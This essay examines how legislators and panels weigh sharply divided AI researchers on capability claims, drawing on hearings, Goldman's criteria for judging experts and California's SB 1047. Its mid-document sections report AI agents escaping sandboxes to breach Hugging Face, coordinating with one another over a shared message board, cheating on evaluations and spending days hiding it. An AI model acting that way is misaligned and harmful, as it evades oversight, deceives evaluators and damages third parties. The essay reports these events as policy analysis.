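# How policymakers weigh sharply divided senior researchers on AI capability claims

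## What senior AI researchers disagree about, and what a lay decision-maker has to go on

Legislators, regulators and their advisers rely on researchers for capability claims, which are statements about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do now or will be able to do by some date. Few officials can check these claims themselves. In most sciences they can rely on agreement among specialists, but some of the most honoured AI researchers contradict one another in public, and officials must decide anyway. Governments have tried to turn divided opinion into advice or law through hearings, appointed panels, international assessments, surveys, scored forecasts and direct tests of the systems. Judging those procedures requires some idea of what the researchers disagree about and how an outsider can decide which researchers to believe.

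### The positions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind the current AI boom. Forlini (2026) noted in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

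Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument for acting on such a number, which is that a person who hears that a bus has a 10% chance of crashing does not get on. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. According to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Hinton thinks the industry is close to this stage, and systems far more intelligent than people might soon follow. Such a system could get rid of people if they stood in the way of its goals, and they would not get a second chance to control it. He wants development to slow down.

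Bengio's public case rests more on safeguards lagging behind the technology than on a probability. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a recurring synthesis of the evidence on general-purpose AI. In a statement carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, he called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge". In an October 2026 open letter, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for a global organisation that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of failures.

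LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applied his phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but he was answering a question about recent incidents in which AI agents got past their limits, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. He blames those incidents on poor oversight and badly built sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their systems. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports a fuller argument he gave at a press event in Seoul. LeCun said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated. He said it does not understand the physical world well enough, and that doing so will require a new kind of system. He also argued that progress comes gradually and in many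 fields at once, so no single all-powerful AI can appear overnight. He opposes slowing development.

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He warns that malicious people could use AI to make biological weapons and that a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity. Anthropic builds the technology anyway, arguing that China may otherwise build it first. Hinton told Kennedy that he welcomes the warnings but is not convinced by the argument about China, while LeCun calls Amodei "deluded".

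### Four questions in one argument

Senior researchers' testimony on AI usually mixes four questions: what AI systems can do now, what they will be able to do by a given date, how much harm will follow, and what the law should be. Only the first two are about capabilities, and each of the four calls for different evidence.

LeCun's remark about replayed knowledge is a claim about current systems, and tests can settle much of it. His exception for mathematics and software is a large one, because AI research consists mostly of both and recursive self-improvement would begin there. His belief in gradual progress is a forecast. Hinton's 10% to 20% is an estimate of harm that rests partly on a forecast of how the technology will develop. Someone could accept that forecast and still put the danger near zero, trusting designers to keep control.

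People's views on AI law do not follow from their views on the other disputed questions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance that AI ends the world at 0% (International Business Times UK, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World*, 2026), yet he has also said that AI companies that lack control of their systems should not release them. LeCun's complaint that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" is a good reason for the containment standards that Hinton and Bengio want, and a legislator can require them without deciding who is right about extinction.

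### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where opposing arguments about AI risk diverge. They had language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series. Two models did each task separately and a third reconciled their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions. The models sorted the premises into five types: factual (what is true now), forecast (what will be true), causal (what leads to what), definitional (what a word means) and evaluative (what is desirable).

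The researchers then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions. On existential risk this gave 9,182 pairs, of which 82% contradicted each other. Within each contradictory pair the models marked the incompatible premises and separated root disagreements from those that would vanish if a root were resolved. If people disagreed at random, each type of premise would cause disputes in proportion to how often speakers use it. It does not:

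| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Speakers cite many facts in their arguments but disagree about causes and forecasts. One worked example compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure.

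Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, so the extraction seems sound. The sample is weaker because one host chose the guests, not all of them are AI researchers, and the recordings stop in March 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. The guests were also discussing risks rather than legislation, and conflicts of value probably grow once a law has to impose burdens on someone.

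Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, are less hopeful that research can settle the forecasts. They divide the field into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", a mixed group who doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, argues that each technology eventually levels off but is replaced by one that improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential and machine superintelligence is destined to arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, considers superintelligence likely if it is technically feasible and current trends continue.

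Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, what time frame a prediction should cover, and what path technology follows over the long run. Knowing how a neural network works does not answer these, and Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed". The split over capability does not match the split over extinction, however. In the podcast material, LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so he is a poor fit for the capability skeptics, and a legislator who counts him as one will misread his testimony.

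### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard formulation of the problem a layperson faces when two experts contradict each other. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between them: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

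Listening to the researchers' arguments helps less than one might hope. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only specialists can assess, from exoteric ones, which anybody can. A novice who cannot judge the esoteric premises may still notice that one speaker answers every objection and the other does not. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that this rewards practised debaters, whether or not they know the subject. The AI dispute poses a further problem because so much of it reaches officials as analogy. Hinton uses an analogy with a bus, and LeCun says that with proper standards AI is safer than building jets. Everyone understands buses and jets, but only specialists can assess whether AI resembles either.

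Counting heads works only if the heads are partly independent. Let H be a claim, x the event that one expert believes it and y the event that a second expert does. The weight of their joint testimony is

P(x, y | H) / P(x, y | not-H) = [P(x | H) / P(x | not-H)] × [P(y | x, H) / P(y | x, not-H)]

If the second expert would follow the first 80% of the time whether or not H is true, the last factor is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the second opinion adds nothing. Hinton trained many of the scientists who led the deep-learning boom, so 400 signatures are worth fewer than 400 separate judgements. Working out how many fewer requires telling healthy reliance on colleagues from herding, which Levy argues only someone with expertise in the field can do. LeCun's charge that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" is an accusation of herding that a senator has no easy way to test. Politicians tend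 not to ask how independent the experts' judgements are. When Hinton and others signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, presented it as the view of "scientists and experts", and Fisher and Severini point out that he passed over deep divisions among them.

Awards barely help a policymaker choose between Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, and governments trusted Bengio with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), for which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of an advisory panel. But the prizes reward past discoveries in machine learning and don't show that the winners can forecast its social effects.

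Interests are easier for an outsider to see, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In AI, there are interests on both sides. Nvidia sells the chips. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds "world models" for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*), so his business depends on his view that AI needs a new kind of system. Amodei sells the product he warns about, and the investor Marc Andreessen has accused chief executives in that position of wanting regulation to shut out competitors. LeCun's view that the warnings are terrible marketing is some evidence against Andreessen's theory. The timing of some warnings is too. *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* (Wright, 2026)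 recalls that Sam Altman spoke of AI ending the world shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has the least visible stake. Goldman's rule favours an unbiased expert over a biased one, so it doesn't help when both have something to sell.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot predict an eclipse can still check an astronomer's prediction by being in the right place on the day. Huang has tried this test on Hinton: "All of his predictions have been wrong." Hinton answers that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making specific predictions, and that AI agents that go rogue and talk to each other, once dismissed as science fiction, now exist. Neither man offers a scored list of predictions. A 10% to 20% chance of extinction over decades cannot be scored in time to be useful, and LeCun's "gradually" has no date. Hinton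 came closer to a testable prediction in November 2026, when he warned of a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). But he said only that AI could cause such an incident, so the absence of one by the end of 2027 would not prove him wrong.

Levy concludes that the five criteria mostly extend trust that people already have, and that applying them well takes expertise that novices lack. That seems largely right for a private citizen, but a legislature is in a better position. Goldman's juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record, whereas a legislative committee can demand documents, pay for tests, appoint a panel or ask witnesses for probabilities with dates attached.

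### The evidence dilemma and three tests

Part of the dispute is about when to act. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", which the law firm Wiggin summarised as a choice between acting quickly on limited evidence and hindering innovation to some degree, or waiting for sufficient evidence and intervening too late. The report leaves that choice to governments. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it covers what AI can do, how its abilities might change and what risks follow, but makes no specific policy recommendations.

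Whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late depends on whether society can recover from AI failures, the question that divided LeCun and Yampolskiy. If it can, waiting does fairly little harm and early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but otherwise waiting may lead to an irreversible catastrophe. This question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute, and officials had not agreed on an answer when the alarm over AI reached Congress in September 2026.

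Officials cannot wait for the researchers to agree, so it makes sense to judge the procedures officials use to weigh the researchers' conflicting claims. Three tests apply to each procedure in the following sections.

- Was its output accurate when somebody later checked it?
- Did it preserve minority views that later mattered?
- Did decision-makers use it, and did it survive challenge?

The accuracy test applies Goldman's use of track records to institutions, which often leave better records than individuals do. The test for minority views guards against losing a correct dissenting view in aggregation, meaning any rule or procedure that turns many expert judgements into one summary. A procedure can do well on both tests and still fail in practice, because ministers ignore its advice or because the advice doesn't withstand opponents' attacks. Many of these procedures' outputs on AI are too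 recent to check, so much of the evidence on accuracy has to come from climate science, pandemics and finance.

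## Legislative hearings and private briefings

Legislators who want to hear from divided experts usually begin with a hearing. In the US Congress, the committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, picks the subject and most of the witnesses. The minority usually chooses one or two, and the rules of both chambers let it demand a day for its own witnesses. Witnesses submit written testimony and get about five minutes to summarise it. Members then take turns questioning anyone on the panel, often for five minutes each.

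The rules for legislative hearings do little to clarify where witnesses disagree. A senator can ask one witness how fast AI is improving and never ask another witness who disagrees to respond. Witnesses have no right to question each other. The committee does not have to say whom it believed, and many hearings produce only a transcript and written testimony.

A UK parliamentary select committee normally ends an inquiry with a report. It invites written evidence, questions witnesses over weeks or months, and then has to agree on a text. Members can propose amendments to the chair's draft and vote on them, and the published minutes show how each member voted. Ministers normally reply within two months. Because the committee's conclusions are in writing, outsiders can check its judgement later.

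### The Lords report of 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 witnesses for its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*. The witnesses disagreed about how large the dangers were and how soon they would arrive, so the committee sorted the risks by date. It expected the most immediate security threats to come from AI making existing malicious activity easier. It thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in the UK was unlikely within three years, but did not rule it out. It considered threats to human existence almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to appear within a decade, and it urged the government not to let them distract from nearer problems.

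The three years end in February 2027, and no AI catastrophe on that scale had happened by early December 2026. The ranking of nearer threats has also held up fairly well. At a US Senate hearing in September 2026, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos said that AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on industrial control systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported his example of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system pointed an attacker to the network that ran the plant and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed only because the utility had changed its default credentials.

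The Hugging Face incident fits the Lords' ranking less well, since no criminal directed those agents. But the committee had warned that there were no indicators that would signal a rapid and uncontrollable rise in capabilities, and called this a blind spot.

Its wording on existential risk is harder to score. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. If the committee meant the same, it left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential threat within a decade, about the figure for which critics consider Hinton an alarmist. The members probably meant a much smaller chance, but readers cannot tell.

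British policy has since moved towards the committee's priorities, though the report was at most one influence. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. In July 2024 ministers promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but a year later they had not published a bill.

### Who faced the same question

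American legislators have heard from many of the leading figures in the AI dispute, but they have rarely asked the same capability question of people who would answer it differently.

| Session | Speakers | Did opposing researchers answer the same capability question? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | No. All three answered a question about rules. |
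| Same subcommittee, July 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), Dario Amodei | No. All three were worried. |
| Senate AI Insight Forums, September to December 2023 | Executives, researchers and civil society groups, often more than 20 at a time | Unclear. The sessions were closed. |
| House Oversight subcommittee roundtable, April 2026 | Executives, academics and policy specialists | No. One member asked everyone about destruction. |
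| Senator Bernie Sanders's briefing, 16 September 2026 | Planned: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra | No sceptic was on the programme. |
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn, Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette | No. Nobody argued for slow progress. |
| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Kokotajlo, Alex Turner; OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google | Partly. The former insiders estimated the risk and the companies could not. |

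The May 2023 panel could have tested how senators weigh conflicting views of AI capability, since Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was a leading critic of large language models and Altman, the head of OpenAI, was selling one. But when Senator John Kennedy put a single question to all three witnesses, he asked what rules they would introduce. Altman wanted an agency to license powerful models, Marcus wanted safety reviews before wide release, as for drugs, and Montgomery, of IBM, wanted rules for particular uses. Marcus's and Altman's positions were closer to each other than either was to Montgomery's.

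Marcus also followed up on one of Altman's answers when the senators did not. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked Altman about his worst nightmare, suggesting that it might be the loss of jobs, and Altman had talked about jobs. Marcus told the senators that he did not think this was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could do significant harm to the world. By September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had announced a framework for legislation. They explained it at a hearing that the law firm Mintz (2023) covered, but Congress did not enact it.

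In July 2023 the subcommittee heard three witnesses who largely agreed about the danger. Amodei made one claim precise enough to check. He said that AI could already fill in some of the missing steps in making biological weapons and that, by extrapolation, there was a substantial risk that the systems expected in two to three years would fill in all of them. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training build such weapons. That decision is consistent with Amodei's forecast but falls well short of confirming it, and the company was judging its own product. A skeptic on the panel might have pressed Amodei to say what result would count against his forecast.

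Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried a different format that autumn, holding nine Insight Forums behind closed doors. Fortune (2023), citing someone in the room, reported that Elon Musk had warned the first forum about risks to civilisation. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked everyone present whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and that they had all raised their hands. People who want very different laws can agree on a question that broad, and the question did not address what AI can do.

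Some of the criticism was about the guest list. According to Communications Daily's *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023), Senator Lindsey Graham compared the event to meeting with beer distributors to tackle alcohol problems. The later forums had a wider mix of guests. Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* lists Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, among 23 experts at the second forum, which Marc Andreessen also attended. Russell and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, took part in a December forum on doomsday scenarios.

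Senators were struck by how much participants agreed. Fortune (2023) reported that Todd Young, a Republican who worked with Schumer, told an audience he had "expected more disagreement" about the role of government and the protection of workers. People can agree on these policy questions and still disagree deeply about capabilities. Participants' written statements are public, but without transcripts outsiders cannot tell whether Russell and Ng answered each other. In May 2024 Schumer, Young and two colleagues published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the lawmaking to committees.

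In April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, came closer to a common question when he asked whether anyone on a roundtable panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) gives the replies. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. Crane asked about harm without specifying a date, and he let panelists change the subject.

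Asking every panellist the same question is also of little use if they all hold the same opinion. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* describes an event at which all four panellists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated. Tegmark put the risk higher than Hinton does.

### September 2026

The alarm in Congress in September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post on X, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reported that Coxon had given up his equity and that current Anthropic employees backed him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human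 extinction "could happen in the next few years".

Within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Sanders invited senators to a private briefing. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators of both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

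On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking AI developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly. Within hours, Altman and Musk said they agreed. The next day the House speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) found both parties split. Johnson wanted lawmakers to meet with AI executives, which put him at odds with Luna. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, while some Democrats preferred safety reviews or mandatory reporting. President Trump largely rejected the alarm. Schumer, the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier model testing and on threats from China and cyberattacks.

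The chief executives had not agreed on a law either. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

Sanders scheduled a one-hour AI briefing for senators on 16 September. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) named Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra as the speakers. Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, so she could speak about evidence she had examined herself. The meeting appears to have gone ahead, because three days later *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported Tegmark's view that concern was breaking through in Washington after a bipartisan Senate briefing.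 It is unclear which senators attended, or whether all three speakers did.

The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* welcomed the absence of AI companies and described the speakers as having no direct stake in how the rules are written. The speakers had no product to sell, but Tegmark's institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and Sanders had already proposed a pause. The briefing did not present LeCun's reasons for thinking the danger is remote.

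On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the broader negotiations had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

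Hawley's subcommittee met the following day. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave the most concrete evidence. According to Liu, Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it. Such evidence lets legislators rely less on anyone's general outlook, though METR needed OpenAI's permission to get it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents and had spent only six days on the premises.

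Two witnesses also forecast when AI research could be automated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, said that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance of automating AI research and development at about 50% by the end of 2028. Both forecasts have dates, so a later committee could check them. Gaudette spoke only about cyberattacks and Paul Ohm, a law professor, only about liability, so no one challenged the forecasts.

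The senators disagreed most sharply over whether China would restrain AI. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, feared that China would not match American limits. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government which restricts the internet so heavily would let AI agents operate unchecked. Much of the case for or against a slowdown depends on who is right, but none of the five witnesses appeared as a China specialist.

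New York's City Council used more legal force than the Senate subcommittee had. On 5 October it held its first hearing of the full 51-member council since 2022, on a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reported that Coxon came voluntarily, while the council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract. Coxon said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was.

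That contrast was useful to the council, since companies asking to be trusted with a risk should have some estimate of it. But the two insiders' figures are not directly comparable, because losing control and a takeover may be different events and neither man gave a date.

### Discounting the warnings

Several Republican senators took the companies' warnings as a sales tactic. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking" from giant companies that wanted government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida recalled that when he was governor, companies that asked for regulation wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products.

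The reasoning is sound within limits. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of danger. Some of what the companies did in September fits this suspicion. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on requirements it says it already meets, and The Next Web noted that a political fund financed by OpenAI's president was spending money to oppose state regulation at the same time. Even a general slowdown could benefit the leading companies.

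The theory explains Coxon poorly, because an employee who leaves and gives up equity does not profit when regulation shuts out competitors. The sacrifice may have been modest after four months, and a whistleblower can gain fame, but Cruz's theory was about market dominance. The theory also does little to explain why people still working at Anthropic would tell the public that their product might kill everyone.

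Scott also objected that people with families should not build something that will kill their families. His objection points to a tension between what these researchers say and what they do. Amodei answers that others would build the technology anyway, while Coxon responded by resigning.

Even if Cruz is right about the executives' motives, he has shown only that their warnings are not evidence about the danger, which could still be large or small. The agents did break into Hugging Face, and Painter's account of the break-in does not depend on Altman's motives.

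Kokotajlo offered the subcommittee a way to test the companies' intentions. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. If the companies really slow down, he argued, the pace of progress towards automating AI research will fall, and observers will know that the talk was not regulatory capture. The test is better than guessing at motives, but it needs data that the companies hold. A slowdown could also mean that research had become harder.

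One senior House Democrat dismissed Coxon on different grounds, telling Solender anonymously that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This rule of thumb saves time because most extreme predictions are wrong. But it can also lead lawmakers to dismiss a correct warning, which matters a great deal if the event is irreversible. The lawmaker supported a select committee on AI so that its members could "do that work for me".

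### False balance

The choice of witnesses at a hearing can mislead policymakers about how researchers are divided. For a House Science Committee hearing on climate science on 29 March 2017, the Republican majority invited Judith Curry, John Christy and Roger Pielke Jr., and the Democrats invited Michael Mann. Mann objected that three of the four witnesses represented a tiny minority who rejected the scientific consensus or played down its significance. A widely cited 2013 review by John Cook and colleagues had found that, among research abstracts that took a position on the cause of recent warming, about 97% attributed it to humans. A panel with one dissenter would need more than 30 witnesses to match that ratio.

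Mann's count was open to dispute, however. Pielke, a political scientist, accepted that human emissions were warming the planet but disagreed with other researchers about matters such as warming's effect on disaster losses. Whether he belonged with the dissenters depended on which claim the committee was considering.

This was an example of false balance, which means giving two positions equal time or weight when the evidence or the number of qualified supporters is far from equal. In the 2017 hearing, the smaller side even had more of the seats. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff measured the problem in the press in *Balance as bias* (2004). They coded how a random sample of 636 articles on global warming, from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002, treated the human contribution to warming, and compared the results with the scientific consensus. About 53% gave roughly equal attention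 to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation explained the warming. Another 35% presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution. Maxwell Boykoff later found that US newspaper coverage no longer diverged significantly from the consensus in 2005 and 2006, so journalists can correct this error.

The Boykoffs could call the coverage biased because they could compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessment of the research, whose main conclusion most specialists accepted. AI has no settled majority view on how fast capabilities will grow or whether people will keep control, and it is unclear who should count as qualified. A machine-learning researcher knows how the systems work, but an economist may know more about how quickly companies adopt them. Seating Hinton opposite LeCun might exaggerate a fringe opinion or represent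 the field fairly, and a committee chair has no agreed count of expert opinion to check. For the same reason, it is hard to show that the panels of July 2023 and September 2026 were biased, even though nobody on them expected slow progress.

On some claims in the AI dispute, such as whether the Hugging Face incident happened, the evidence is so lopsided that giving both sides equal time would mislead the audience. LeCun blames the incident on bad sandboxes, but he does not deny that it happened. On forecasts, a chair can do more by changing the questions than by changing who testifies. The chair could ask every witness for the probability that AI systems will do most AI research without human help by the end of 2028. This would take a few minutes and put Kokotajlo's 50% and a sceptic's number in the same transcript.

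## An appointed expert panel after a vetoed bill: California, 2024 to 2026

A government can give the dispute to an appointed panel, which has months to work and must agree on a text, instead of holding more hearings. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models while leading researchers argued over it in public. The governor vetoed the bill and then asked a group of academics what a better law should be based on. A second bill followed in 2025. Both bills and the group's report are public, so outsiders can compare them to see how much the experts changed the legislation.

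### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to adopt a written safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

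Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would approve the detailed regulations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

### What the researchers were arguing about

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, and in August 2024 they signed a joint letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig that called it the minimum needed for effective regulation. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped start the deep-learning boom. Most of the industry also opposed it. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* quotes OpenAI's argument that the bill would "stifle innovation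 and push talent out of California".

The dispute was only partly about what AI can do. The supporters' case depended on the claim that models not much larger than those of 2024 might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. LeCun rejected that claim and said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk.

Ng mainly objected to what the bill chose to regulate. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. Li thought it unfair for the bill to hold the original developer responsible for what other people did with a modified model. She also feared that a shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Neither argument depends on how fast AI will improve, so a legislator could fully accept Hinton's forecast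 and still vote against the bill for Li's reasons.

Li's point about shutdown was weak, because the requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, but her point about modified models was much stronger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that June, compared the data needed to modify a model with the data used to train it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was reportedly trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. Yet the bill left the original developer responsible until somebody else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to modify the model, nearly a third of the threshold for a new one. The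 staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of modifications.

### How the bill passed anyway

The Senate had already approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. In describing the risks, Assembly staff gave members a one-sided view of expert opinion. They quoted the 2023 statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio had signed and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but no researcher who doubted the danger.

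The staff were more cautious about capabilities. They thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and they acknowledged that models at the bill's threshold might be harmless. Their solution was to let a state body change the threshold starting in 2027 as evidence came in. Members could therefore vote for tests on a few very expensive models, none of which existed yet, without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun was right.

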